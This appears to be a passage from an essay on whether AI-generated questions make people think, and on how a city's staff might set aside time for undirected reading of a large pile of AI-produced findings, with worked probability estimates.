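Some early evidence suggests that questions from machines can make people think. *Student-Reported Cognitive Engagement with Structured Generative-AI Questioning* (Liu, Ji and Zhang, 2026) collected reflections from students in a critical-thinking course at a Chinese university. Students more often discussed assumptions, evidence and uncertainty when they wrote about questions from an AI system. But they were reporting on their own thinking, in a course designed to encourage it. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026),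 people compared a direct answer with replies that ended in a question, and said which would make them more curious. Their expectations may differ from what they would go on to ask.

It is less clear whether machines can find the right questions by themselves. Models have been poor at identifying in advance what their own forecasts hinge on. OpenAI gave its model the problems behind the company's impressive mathematical results, so those results don't show how well the model asks questions. Models may quickly get better at finding questions, but people would still have to judge their suggestions. These are harder to check than the price of moving a warehouse, and judging them would take some of the understanding that focused explanations leave out.

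The city could also reserve some staff time for reading that isn't tied to a particular decision. Suppose one finding in 200 would suggest a better plan to somebody who read it in full, and the staff read 50 a month, chosen at random. They would have a 22% chance of reading at least one such finding in a month and a 95% chance in a year. These chances are the same whether the AI system has produced ten thousand findings or ten million, but the staff would miss far more useful ideas in the larger pile. They would find about three a year, out of 50 in the smaller pile or 50,000 in the larger one.

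Protecting this time from budget cuts is harder. An office that judges reading by its effect on pending decisions will see no value in undirected reading and will cut it in the first bad year. The staff could record the ideas that came from undirected reading and what each one saved. But with three ideas a year, most of which the city won't adopt, they would need a long time to build a convincing record.
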